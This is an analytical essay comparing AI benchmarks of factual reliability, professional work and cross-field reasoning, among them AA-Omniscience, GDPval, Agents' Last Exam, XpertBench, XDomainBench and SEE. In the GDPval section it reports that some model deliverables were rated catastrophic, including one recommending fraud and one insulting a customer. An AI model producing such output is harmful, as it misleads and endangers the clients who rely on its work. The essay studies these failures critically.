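Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the launch by answering more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Gemini 3 Pro still almost never declined to answer, and VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate was 88%.

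Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved in the opposite way, by cutting wrong answers nearly in half, which accounts for almost all of its 20-point gain on the index. Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy at 55%, about the same as before, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* puts its hallucination rate at about 50%. GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored about 14 points lower on the index because it rarely declined to answer.

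Anthropic's models gained mainly by knowing more. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 65% accuracy and an index of 43. Per 100 questions, it got 29 more right than Claude 4.1 Opus and about 9 fewer wrong. Its hallucination rate was higher because it abstained less. More guessing can't explain the higher accuracy, because to match it Claude 4.1 Opus would have needed to get right 29 of the 33 questions per 100 that it partly answered or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis also changed its grading models over this period, and it reports that an upgrade that August raised scores slightly, though by far less than this gain (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

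Larger models also tend to know more without being better at abstaining. Jackson and colleagues found that among models with public weights, accuracy rose with size but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 on the index because Llama's hallucination rate was relatively low, at 51%.

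Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The results are from early November 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Carbon may know more than its 59% accuracy suggests, because it may have withheld some answers that would have been right. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its absence from the top three implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

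The new version has 3,000 questions. To make it, Artificial Analysis removed old questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, then added new ones. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, so Carbon's 54 probably understates the progress since launch. The leaderboard lists Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with a "fallback", which suggests a second model may have answered some questions for them. If so, their scores measure a combination of models.

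### Differences between fields

No model led in every domain at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 in health and the combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in that last domain but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues advise people to choose a model for the field they need. A hospital planner following that advice in 2025 would have consulted one company's model about infections and another's about building law, losing some of the convenience of a single expert in everything.

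All three of those leaders now have successors. The current leaderboard shows an overall leader and a colour chart of the domains, with green for the best score in each domain and red for the worst. The chart helps users choose between models for legal questions, but it doesn't show whether a given model is more reliable in law than in health, because the colours compare models only within a domain. It also gives no hallucination rate for each domain.

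Even exact figures would be uncertain for narrow fields. The new version averages about 71 questions per topic, so a model that knows 60% of a topic could score about 11 points higher or lower by chance alone. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. A good score in law is therefore weak evidence that a model can advise on Brazilian or Japanese law.

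### One penalty for medicine and trivia

In the index, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. That may suit history questions, but a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a right one does good.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). The index uses k = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the model should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

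The choice of penalty can change the ranking. With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, Model A scores 55 − 40k and Model B scores 40 − 10k. They tie at k = 0.5, with Model A ahead at smaller penalties and Model B ahead at larger ones. The two current models, Fable 5.1 and Carbon, tie at almost the same penalty. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. Its total falls below zero once the penalty is slightly more than three times the credit for a right answer, whereas Carbon's stays positive until the penalty is about 13 times the credit.

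These figures are valid only if the models would behave the same way whatever the penalty for a mistake. A model might abstain more often if told that a mistake would lose it nine points, but the test never states a penalty, so its results can't show whether models would adjust.

Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty in a future version, because they think the current one is harsh on models that try to answer. This might suit low-stakes questions but would make the index a worse guide for medicine. A single score can't serve both purposes, so a hospital would do better to apply its own penalty to the counts of right and wrong answers.

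Declining to answer can also do harm. A planner who gets no answer can phone a lawyer, but someone facing an emergency on a ship may have nobody else to ask.

### What web search fixes

AA-Omniscience tests models without web search, though most professional use allows it. Artificial Analysis argued at the launch that models still need their own knowledge to search well. A model that doesn't recognize "MCP" as the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

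Search reduces errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, each followed by two more. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. It was the best system tested, though newer models have since replaced it.

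Search reduced both wrong references and claims that the cited source didn't support, but unsupported claims remained more common. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's references that were wrong fell from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who only confirms that a cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, show a similar problem. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, describes the startup Oumi's analysis of 4,326 searches, done for the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of overviews whose linked pages didn't support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Many of these unsupported answers were right, but a user without expertise couldn't have confirmed them by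 following the links.

Google objects that the test questions don't reflect what people search for, and Oumi relied on AI tools that can make mistakes. In Google's internal tests, Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time without search. Subtracting Oumi's 9% error rate from that 28% would not measure the benefit of search, because the two tests differ.

Search and recall may also improve at different speeds. Google DeepMind (2025) tests them separately in its FACTS benchmarks. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55% on the search questions and by 35% on questions that models answer from memory. No model scored 70% or higher overall at that time.

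### How people would score

Artificial Analysis intended the questions to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answers. But Jackson and colleagues report no results from experts, so AA-Omniscience has no expert baseline like GPQA's.

If the 42 topics were equally large, a human specialist who answered every question in one topic correctly and abstained on the rest would score 2.4. That would have earned at least fourth place at launch, but it is far below Carbon's 54. A specialist who also answered questions on other topics would probably score lower, unless more than half of those answers were right.

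The score of a team with one specialist for each topic is harder to predict. It might be 90, or it might be 30 because many of the questions are about version numbers and dates that specialists normally look up. With reference works, the specialists could probably find most of the answers, since the questions come from published sources, but they would take much longer than a model. Nobody has measured how often specialists would give a confident wrong answer under the same instructions, so Carbon's low rate of wrong answers can't yet count as a realized advantage over them.

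## Professional work in 44 occupations: GDPval

Most specialists earn their living by producing work for a client or manager to judge, such as legal opinions or spreadsheets, rather than by giving short answers. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on producing documents of this kind. Professionals compare the results with work by someone in the same occupation, so GDPval has an expert baseline for every occupation it covers, which Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience lack.

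### From economic sectors to tasks

For *GDPval*, named after gross domestic product (GDP), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o to classify the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation as digital or non-digital, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The method favours large, well-paid office occupations and excludes work that people do mainly with their hands.

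People in these occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and they had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a report, a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours, and the longest take weeks. At least three other people reviewed each task.

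The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The published results come from a "gold" subset of 220, or five per occupation.

### Blind comparisons and "wins plus ties"

To score a model, OpenAI gave other professionals from the same occupation the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and asked them to rank the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

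The grading was not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Graders who disliked or admired AI could have let these clues influence their judgments.

The main result is the percentage of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work better than the expert's (a win) or equally good (a tie). A model is level with the experts when it wins as often as it loses, which gives a score of 50% plus half the percentage of ties. A score of 50%, which people often read as equality, therefore means equality only if there are no ties. If 10% of comparisons were ties, a model would need 55% to be level with the experts. At 50%, it would win 40% of comparisons and lose 50%.

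A score of 50% means that graders preferred the model's work half the time on the tasks OpenAI chose, not that the model can do half of a job. The score also depends on which professional the model is compared with. GDPval's experts had written the requests they answered, so they probably understood better than any outsider what a good answer should contain. A professional seeing the request for the first time might have been easier to beat.

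Two human graders who judged the same pair of deliverables agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to grade the deliverables, and its grades matched those of human graders 66% of the time.

### The results of 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with a combined win and tie rate of 47.6%. CoinGeek reports 38.8% for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues use a rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o in their cost calculations, and they describe the progress of OpenAI's models as roughly linear over time. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are dated. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has long tables of test results but no GDPval score.

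Claude's main strength was the appearance of its documents and slides, while GPT-5's was following instructions and calculating correctly. Formatting was the most common reason GPT-5 lost. For example, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A longer prompt with instructions to check its pages as images removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Part of the gap between GPT-5 and the experts therefore came from presentation and had little to do with knowledge of the field.

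Results varied widely between occupations, with every model having a low win rate in some and several models coming close to the experts in others. By sector, the strongest models nearly matched the experts in government, retail trade and wholesale trade. The variation is good evidence that a model's professional skill is uneven, but it is a poor guide to any one occupation because each had only five tasks. Always winning one of those tasks instead of always losing it raises a model's win rate by 20 percentage points. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

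An average win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They rated about 29% of these "bad" or "catastrophic", the two worst categories. About 3% were "catastrophic", which covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the expert's, and in 23% of cases the new graders preferred the model's version. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, roughly 18 of every 100 deliverables were unfit for use and about two could have done serious harm. The paper gives no such ratings for the experts' work, so these figures don't show whether professionals make dangerous mistakes less often.

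These errors determine how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole task alone if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R is the expert's checking time, H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w is the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 produced a draft about 90 times faster than the expert, so M was four or five minutes. The expert saves time only if w is above (M + R)/H, which is about 28%. GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, made the work 1.12 times faster, while GPT-4o made it slower.

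The 109-minute figure applies only if the person checking the draft works in the occupation. Someone who wants a lawyer's memo, an engineer's drawing and an accountant's forecast from one model can check at most one of them properly, and would need help to get the saving on the others.

### What a complete brief leaves out

GDPval's requests contain everything needed for the task. A model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions or receive comments on a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, unwritten knowledge of a workplace, or conversations between people. To test the effect of a less complete brief, they cut the requests to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where in the files to find a number and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mostly because it struggled to work out the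 missing context.

Each task also belongs to a single occupation. For the hospital's isolation wing, a test like GDPval would have separate specialists grade an infection-control protocol, a memo on liability and a ventilation design. A model could match all three specialists and still miss the danger from smoke. Some GDPval tasks may well draw on more than one field, as much professional work does, but the scores don't separate them from the others. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can match experienced professionals in many fields, but not that it can combine what it knows across them.

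### When every item must be right

A grader who compares two documents can prefer the one with a mistake if the rest of it is better. Other tests leave less room for this. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, classifies GDPval's method as expert assessment, whereas several similar tests use a language model to check the work against a list, and one uses fixed rules.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) combines a strict list of criteria with the vague requests that GDPval avoids. Professionals wrote 50 healthcare tasks, which would take a person about 14 hours on average, and 80 finance tasks, which would take about 17. Each request is short, and the model must work out which documents matter and whether the request rests on a mistake. A typical task has around 50 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The best of 30 model configurations,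 which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

A model can score this low even when most of its work is correct. If it meets each of 50 criteria with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p⁵⁰. A model that meets 97% of the criteria passes about 22% of the time, and one that meets 90% passes about 0.5% of the time. On that simple assumption, the best and the median configuration differ by only a few criteria per task. But Finley and colleagues also describe models that accepted a premise the files contradicted, or carried a wrong input through an otherwise consistent analysis. Requiring every criterion to be met is fairer in such cases, because one error spoils the result.

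*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of score for the same answers. Its test, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from 238 business-school cases in 18 disciplines. In one question, the model writes a Supreme Court opinion on a patent settlement between two drug companies. In another, it advises a hospital on whether to promote a brilliant division chief who works badly with colleagues. A language model checks each answer against criteria taken from the instructor's solution.

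Agents' Last Exam, a test led by the University of California, Berkeley, also reports both an average score with partial credit and the share of tasks fully completed. The table compares the two tests.

| Test | Model | Partial credit | Everything right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BusinessCaseBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| BusinessCaseBench | GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| BusinessCaseBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 32.0% |
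| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tasks | GPT-5.5 | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam, one or more tasks per field | GPT-5.5 | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tasks | GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 0.0% |

In the main comparison of Patel and colleagues, the leading model, Sonnet 4.6, met every criterion on 49.6% of the questions. Claude Fable 5, which they added later, reached 50.9%, too small a difference to count as progress. Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% partial credit. With about 14 criteria per question, it would have met every criterion on only about 18% of the questions if its misses were independent, so they must cluster in certain questions. The same may be true of DAYJOB, in which case the best model there gets fewer than 97% of the items right.

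Scores varied more between disciplines than between models. Averaged over the three models, the share of complete answers ranged from 25.8% in operations and service management to 82.5% in decision analysis. In finance, the models earned 85.9% partial credit on cases about real companies and 70.9% on cases about invented ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included information about the real companies. If so, some of the apparent financial analysis is recall, and the lower figure is a better guide for a user asking about a small, unknown firm.

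Requiring complete answers is harsh for a question about whom to promote, because a good adviser might disagree with the instructor. But BusinessCaseBench is too lenient in another way, because it doesn't deduct points for false statements outside the checklist.

### Berkeley's test of 55 fields

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to cover every kind of work that people do mainly on a computer. They grouped US occupations into 55 fields and collected projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed. Models control a computer that has the software an expert would use. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

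Where possible, a program checks the result instead of a person or a language model. The program often checks a precondition first. For example, instructions for a milling machine score zero if the tool would collide with the workpiece, however good the finished surface would have been.

When the paper appeared in June 2026, the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, fully completed 24.0% of about 150 public tasks. No system completed more than one of the 38 hardest. The leading models scored highest on average in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment. Business and legal work came in the middle, and education was lowest, at under 25%. The good result in agriculture is surprising because the popular exams test it so little, though people do these tasks with software.

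Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of one system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. In about three quarters of them, the model had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, often by writing an improvised script where an expert would have opened specialized software. Sun and colleagues conclude that missing domain knowledge limits the models more than trouble carrying out the steps. That may be right, but a model can also know what the software does and avoid it because it is better at writing scripts.

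They count only 16 of their 55 fields as covered by GDPval and 20 by Humanity's Last Exam. These counts may be inexact, because a language model helped classify the fields and the team had a reason to emphasize gaps in older tests. Still, 44 occupations are clearly a small part of professional work, so doing well across GDPval's list doesn't show that a model would do well across all of it.

The best systems no longer score below 25%. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised set of 122 public tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%. The next four models, from four different product lines, are within about four points of it, a gap that chance could explain with so few tasks. Some of the improvement since June probably comes from the revision. GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% in Snorkel AI's earlier listing to 42.6% on the new version, and Claude Opus 5.5 went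 from 38.2% to 43.4%.

OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for Astra on this exam. It is unclear from the results table whether this is a pass rate. It is more likely an average with partial credit, because it is far above both pass rates that Snorkel AI reports for the model.

### One model or the best of all models

Claims about how well AI performs in finance, law and education often combine the best result in each field, and those results can come from different models. *XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance, April 2026) shows how much this matters. The test has 1,346 tasks written by professionals and researchers, such as comparing two defence companies for a credit-rating committee. The main results use 245 of these tasks, on which a model earns weighted credit for each item it satisfies on an expert's checklist. The table gives the three best models' scores in the five largest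 fields. The averages and the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Doubao 2.0 Pro | Best of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 73.3% | 84.7% | 73.8% | 84.7% |
| Law | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| Education | 58.0% | 59.3% | 55.4% | 59.3% |
| Engineering and applied sciences | 49.6% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 83.0% | 80.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
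| Average of the five | 65.9% | 66.4% | 63.8% | 68.4% |

None of the other 11 models beat all three of these in any field. GPT-5.4 led in finance by nearly 11 points. Claude Opus 4.6 led in law, but by less than a point, which is too little to be meaningful with a sample of this size. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for expert work and that users should choose one for each field.

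Someone who followed that advice would average 68.4%, only two points more than the 66.4% they would get by using GPT-5.4 for everything. Nearly all of that gain comes from engineering and the humanities, where Claude was ahead. Using both models can also increase breadth, depending on the required level. At 81%, GPT-5.4 qualifies only in finance and Claude only in the humanities, so each has a breadth of one and together they have a breadth of two. At 60%, each model has a breadth of three, and so do the two together.

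ByteDance had an interest in the ranking because it makes Doubao, which came third overall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and gave its own the lowest overall score, so there is no sign of bias towards its own answers.

Patel and colleagues calculated that always picking the best of the three models' answers would raise the partial-credit score on BusinessCaseBench from 88.4% to 92.8%. They take this as evidence that the required knowledge exists somewhere among the models, since only 6.2% of the individual criteria were missed by all three. But reaching 92.8% requires someone who already knows which answer is best. A hospital planner with three conflicting memos on liability, for example, would need a lawyer to choose between them. Some of the gain is also luck, because the best of three attempts by a single model would beat that model's average too.

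### Twelve accountants

Unlike GDPval, the strict tests include no human scores in their main results, so a pass rate of 24% can't show that a model is worse than a professional. In October 2026, Mercor, which recruits experts and sells data and tests to AI developers, published a rare comparison of the two, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years of experience on average, to work through four exercises in closing a company's books at the end of a month. The accountants had to find the right figures in the company's files, calculate with them and deliver a table.

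The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual scores from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. The cost per criterion met was $0.21 with Claude and $10.35 with an accountant. Those costs don't include the time needed to check the model's work, and in GDPval that checking used up most of the saving.

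This is an actual advantage over the 12 accountants, but a narrow one. All twenty of the model's attempts at the four exercises were perfect, but its true failure rate on them could still be as high as about 14%, and the result is weak evidence about other exercises. The accountants worked without colleagues or any background on the company, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with a team.

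Mercor also used simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting test. The task writers had designed the originals to make models fail, with small requirements that were easy to overlook and affected every later figure, so one missed number could ruin a score. They expected a junior accountant to get only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton concedes that the exercises tested what models do best, searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out talking to clients and asking the right questions.

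Mercor had a commercial interest in finding that models have outgrown ordinary professional tasks, because that is a reason to buy harder ones. Barton ends by recommending tests of work that no single person could do. But the company published the main objections with the result, and says it considered withholding the result because people might misread it. An accounting firm without a product to sell could repeat the exercise with its own staff and files, and with a grader who doesn't know which tables came from a model.

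## Questions that need several fields: XDomainBench and SEE

The tests described so far either keep to one field per question or don't report separately on questions that mix fields, so they can't show whether a model would notice the danger of smoke in the hospital's isolation room. Three tests from 2026 mix fields on purpose. In two of them, XDomainBench and Science Edge Evaluation (SEE), models score lower on the mixed questions. Questions that span several fields usually also have more parts to get wrong, so the lower scores aren't enough to conclude that models are bad at combining what they know.

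### The score that separate parts predict

To decide how the isolation room's fans should run during a fire, a model has to know how germs travel, how smoke moves, what the fans can do and what the law requires. If it gets each part right 90% of the time, and its mistakes on different parts are independent, it gets all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A model that scores 90% on single-field questions and 66% on four-field questions may therefore have no trouble combining fields.

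A score well below 66% would suggest that it does. If the model solved only 40% of the four-part questions, it would be failing about two in five of those where it knew every part. Comparing the 40% with the 90% average for the parts would exaggerate the problem, because even a model that combined fields perfectly would score only about 66%.

The mistakes may not be independent, however. If they all fell on the same questions, the model would get every part right 90% of the time. If they never fell on the same question, each part would spoil a different tenth of the questions, which would leave 60%. In general, if the model's accuracy on part i is pᵢ, the share of questions with every part right lies between

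max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) and the smallest pᵢ.

In this example, only a score below 60% would prove that combining the parts causes extra failures. The lower limit drops to zero when average accuracy on k parts is 1 − 1/k or less, which is 50% for two parts and 75% for four. On average, models fail most of the single-field questions in both XDomainBench and SEE, so even a very low score on the mixed questions can't prove that they combine fields badly.

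### A fall at the second domain

*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,598 conversations of about six questions each. Each conversation draws on one to four of 20 domains, ranging from physics and medicine to music and sport. Language models wrote the questions, based on items in public quiz and school collections such as TriviaQA and SciQ. Three models checked how much each question relied on each domain. Six PhD students then inspected half of the material and found problems in 0.4% of it. The tested models had no search tools but could see the earlier part of the conversation.

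The main score, recall, is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. A session counts as a success if recall averages at least 50% over its questions. The table shows the averages for six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on questions with definite answers. The last two columns compare GPT-5.2 with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with only about three billion weights.

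| Domains | Recall, large models | Success, large models | Success, GPT-5.2 | Success, Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28.8% | 38.7% | 42.5% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 28.1% | 28.8% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 26.7% | 25.2% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 29.9% |

As the number of domains grows, recall falls steadily, and slightly faster at the end. The success rate drops 10.6 points with the second domain and only one more point after that, so the third and fourth domains must mostly have lowered recall in sessions that had already failed or had passed by a wide margin. Gong and colleagues call the decline a "reasoning collapse" that speeds up as domains are added, but the success rate does not fall in that way.

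If combining fields were the main difficulty, a third and a fourth field should add to it. The sudden fall at the second domain suggests that something else also changed there. The source of the opening question may matter. Single-domain sessions seem to open with a question from the public collections, which the models may have seen in training, while mixed sessions open with a newly written one. The opening questions may also be harder for mixed sessions. On the paper's own scale from 0 to 1, their average difficulty rises from 0.39 to 0.49 at the second domain, then to 0.54 and 0.55 at the third and fourth. Combining domains may have made the questions harder, as Gong and colleagues believe, but the model that wrote them may also have made them harder for other reasons.

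The mix of questions also changed with the number of domains. Factual questions make up 57% of the single-domain questions but only 13% of the four-domain ones, 72% of which call for reasoning. Gong and colleagues adjusted their averages for this and also reported each kind separately. Recall on the reasoning questions fell only modestly, from 37.5% with one domain to 32.9% with four (33.6% with two and 35.9% with three). The largest fall was on multiple-choice questions, from 31.8% to 15.2%. Random guessing among four options should score 25%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain the 15.2%. Some models may have answered in the wrong format, or some of the official answers, which three language models chose by vote, may be wrong.

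The paper's success rates are also inconsistent. One set of averages across all the models falls from 40.2% with one domain to 29.3% with four, and another falls from 14.3% to 7.2%. In both sets, nearly all of the drop occurs when a second domain is added, so that pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### The parts compared with the whole

To isolate the effect of combining domains, Gong and colleagues measured recall on the first question of each mixed session, which no earlier mistake could affect. They compared it with average recall on the single-domain items that the question combines. With two domains, recall fell from 19.6% on the separate items to 16.3% on the combined question. With three it fell from 19.2% to 13.3%, and with four from 19.9% to 14.7%.

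These comparisons are with the average of the parts, so some fall is expected even from a model that combines fields perfectly. If every part had to be right and the parts were independent, multiplying the parts' scores would predict about 4% for two domains, 0.7% for three and 0.2% for four. The models did far better than that. The predictions are rough because recall gives credit for partly correct answers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many combined questions don't need every part, and that a model could often earn its credit from one domain alone.

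Some combinations even raised the score. Recall was 48.6% on questions that combined biology and medicine, compared with 34.1% on the separate items. Gong and colleagues suggest that some fields help each other. Biology and medicine also share so much material that combining them may be more like asking about a single field.

### Small models and neighbouring fields

Llama-3.2-3B trails GPT-5.2 by 11 points in single-domain sessions but leads it by three points in four-domain sessions. Anthropic's small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, also does better than the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet with four domains, succeeding in 37.7% of sessions compared with 24.4%. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, succeeds in 49.4%, more than any of these four models.

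The four-domain score probably depends on something other than expertise, such as how a model words its answers, though GPT-5.2 may really be no better than a tiny model at combining four fields. Extra words don't lower recall, so a long answer that happens to include the expected terms can beat a short one that is right but uses different terms. Gong and colleagues checked for this by having language models grade the answers for meaning. Average accuracy was then higher but still fell, from 37.1% with one domain to 26.8% with four, so word matching doesn't explain the overall fall. The paper gives only averages for this check, so word matching may still explain how the models ranked.

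The choice of domains makes the results harder to apply to the hospital. Gong and colleagues wanted realistic combinations, so they used software to measure how similar the questions in different domains were and grouped each domain with the most similar ones. Typical groups are biology, chemistry, engineering and physics, or literature, philosophy, psychology and sociology. None of the 42 combinations includes law or mathematics. Combining medicine and building law might be much harder for a model than combining biology and chemistry, or the model might make fewer mistakes because distant fields are easier to keep apart.

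These two facts weaken the case for a collapse in reasoning. A test that ranks a three-billion-parameter model above GPT-5.2 is poor evidence about the limits of strong models, and a test built from neighbouring fields provides little evidence about distant ones. The models tested still did worse in mixed sessions than in single-domain ones. Gong and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and say it doesn't cover every possible cause. All of the best-known models they tested now have successors.

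### Questions from laboratory evidence

SEE is closer to specialist work. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Researchers with postgraduate training wrote them, drawing on published papers and their own unpublished experiments. The questions come with evidence such as a spectrum, a microscope image or a Western blot, which shows the proteins in a sample as dark bands. One question combines chemical structures, Western blots and a plot of statistical results, and another combines microscope images with calculations and curves showing how a material stretches. At least two specialists checked each question.

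The team, mainly from the Chinese company Alibaba, tested 28 models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best with 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 53.2%. The lowest score was 16.3%. SEE is therefore difficult even for current models.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 30.6%, but Han and colleagues counted its 500 refusals as wrong answers. It got 55.5% of the other 616 questions right, though these may have been easier than the ones it refused. Anthropic's safety filters stopped its models from answering some questions about viruses and other pathogens. Such a refusal is as unhelpful to a biologist as the model not knowing the answer, but it shows little about what the model knows.

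SEE also gives some evidence on whether broad models are worse at science than models trained for it. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, while four models specialized in science averaged 25.0%. All four specialized models belong to the Intern family, and Han and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't separate specialization from model size or training. The best specialized model, Intern-S2, scored 32.8% and beat eight of the general models, including Claude Opus 5.5 when its refusals are counted. So a general model can outscore a specialized one at science, but the comparison doesn't show that specialization makes a model perform worse.

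### The penalty for crossing disciplines

The 28 models averaged 38.6% accuracy on the 602 questions within one discipline and 32.0% on the 514 that cross disciplines. With this many questions, the 6.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two groups have different mixes of subjects, however. Biology supplies 61% of the single-discipline questions. Of the questions that cross disciplines, 346 combine chemistry with materials science, 164 combine chemistry with biology, and only three involve all three disciplines. Just 13 questions cover materials science alone, so we can't tell from the scores whether chemistry and materials science are hard to combine or whether materials science is hard on its own.

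A rough calculation from the published averages gives an accuracy of about 44% on chemistry alone, 36% on biology alone, and 32% on questions that combine the two. Adding biology to a chemistry question seems to lower accuracy by about 12 points, and adding chemistry to a biology question by only about four. If a mixed question consisted of one typical question from each field, and the model had to get both right, the independence baseline would be 0.44 × 0.36, or about 16%. As in XDomainBench, the models score below the average of the two single-field accuracies but well above their product.

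Han and colleagues also labelled each question with its sub-fields, such as analytical chemistry or immunology, from a list of 17.

| Sub-field labels | Questions | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 39.5% |
| 2 | 416 | 39.3% |
| 3 | 458 | 32.7% |
| 4 | 137 | 30.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 42.1% |

In SEE, scores barely change with a second label and fall with a third, whereas in XDomainBench they fell with the second domain. If combining fields lowered scores by a fixed amount, the two patterns should look more alike, though SEE's sub-fields are much narrower than most of XDomainBench's domains. Only nine questions have five labels, which is too few to show a recovery. Han and colleagues warn that the number of labels "does not isolate task difficulty or establish a causal effect". A specialist who writes a question about three sub-fields may also add more images and more steps, and either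 could lower the score.

### Misread images and faulty inferences

Another way to look for failures of integration is to examine the wrong answers. Two language models sorted 19,595 of them by main cause, and specialists reviewed every label. The most common cause was reading an image imprecisely, such as taking a wrong value from a graph, with a median share of 33.4% per model. The second most common, with 21.5%, was letting prior knowledge override the evidence. In these cases, a model saw something that resembled a familiar molecule or mechanism and gave the familiar answer.

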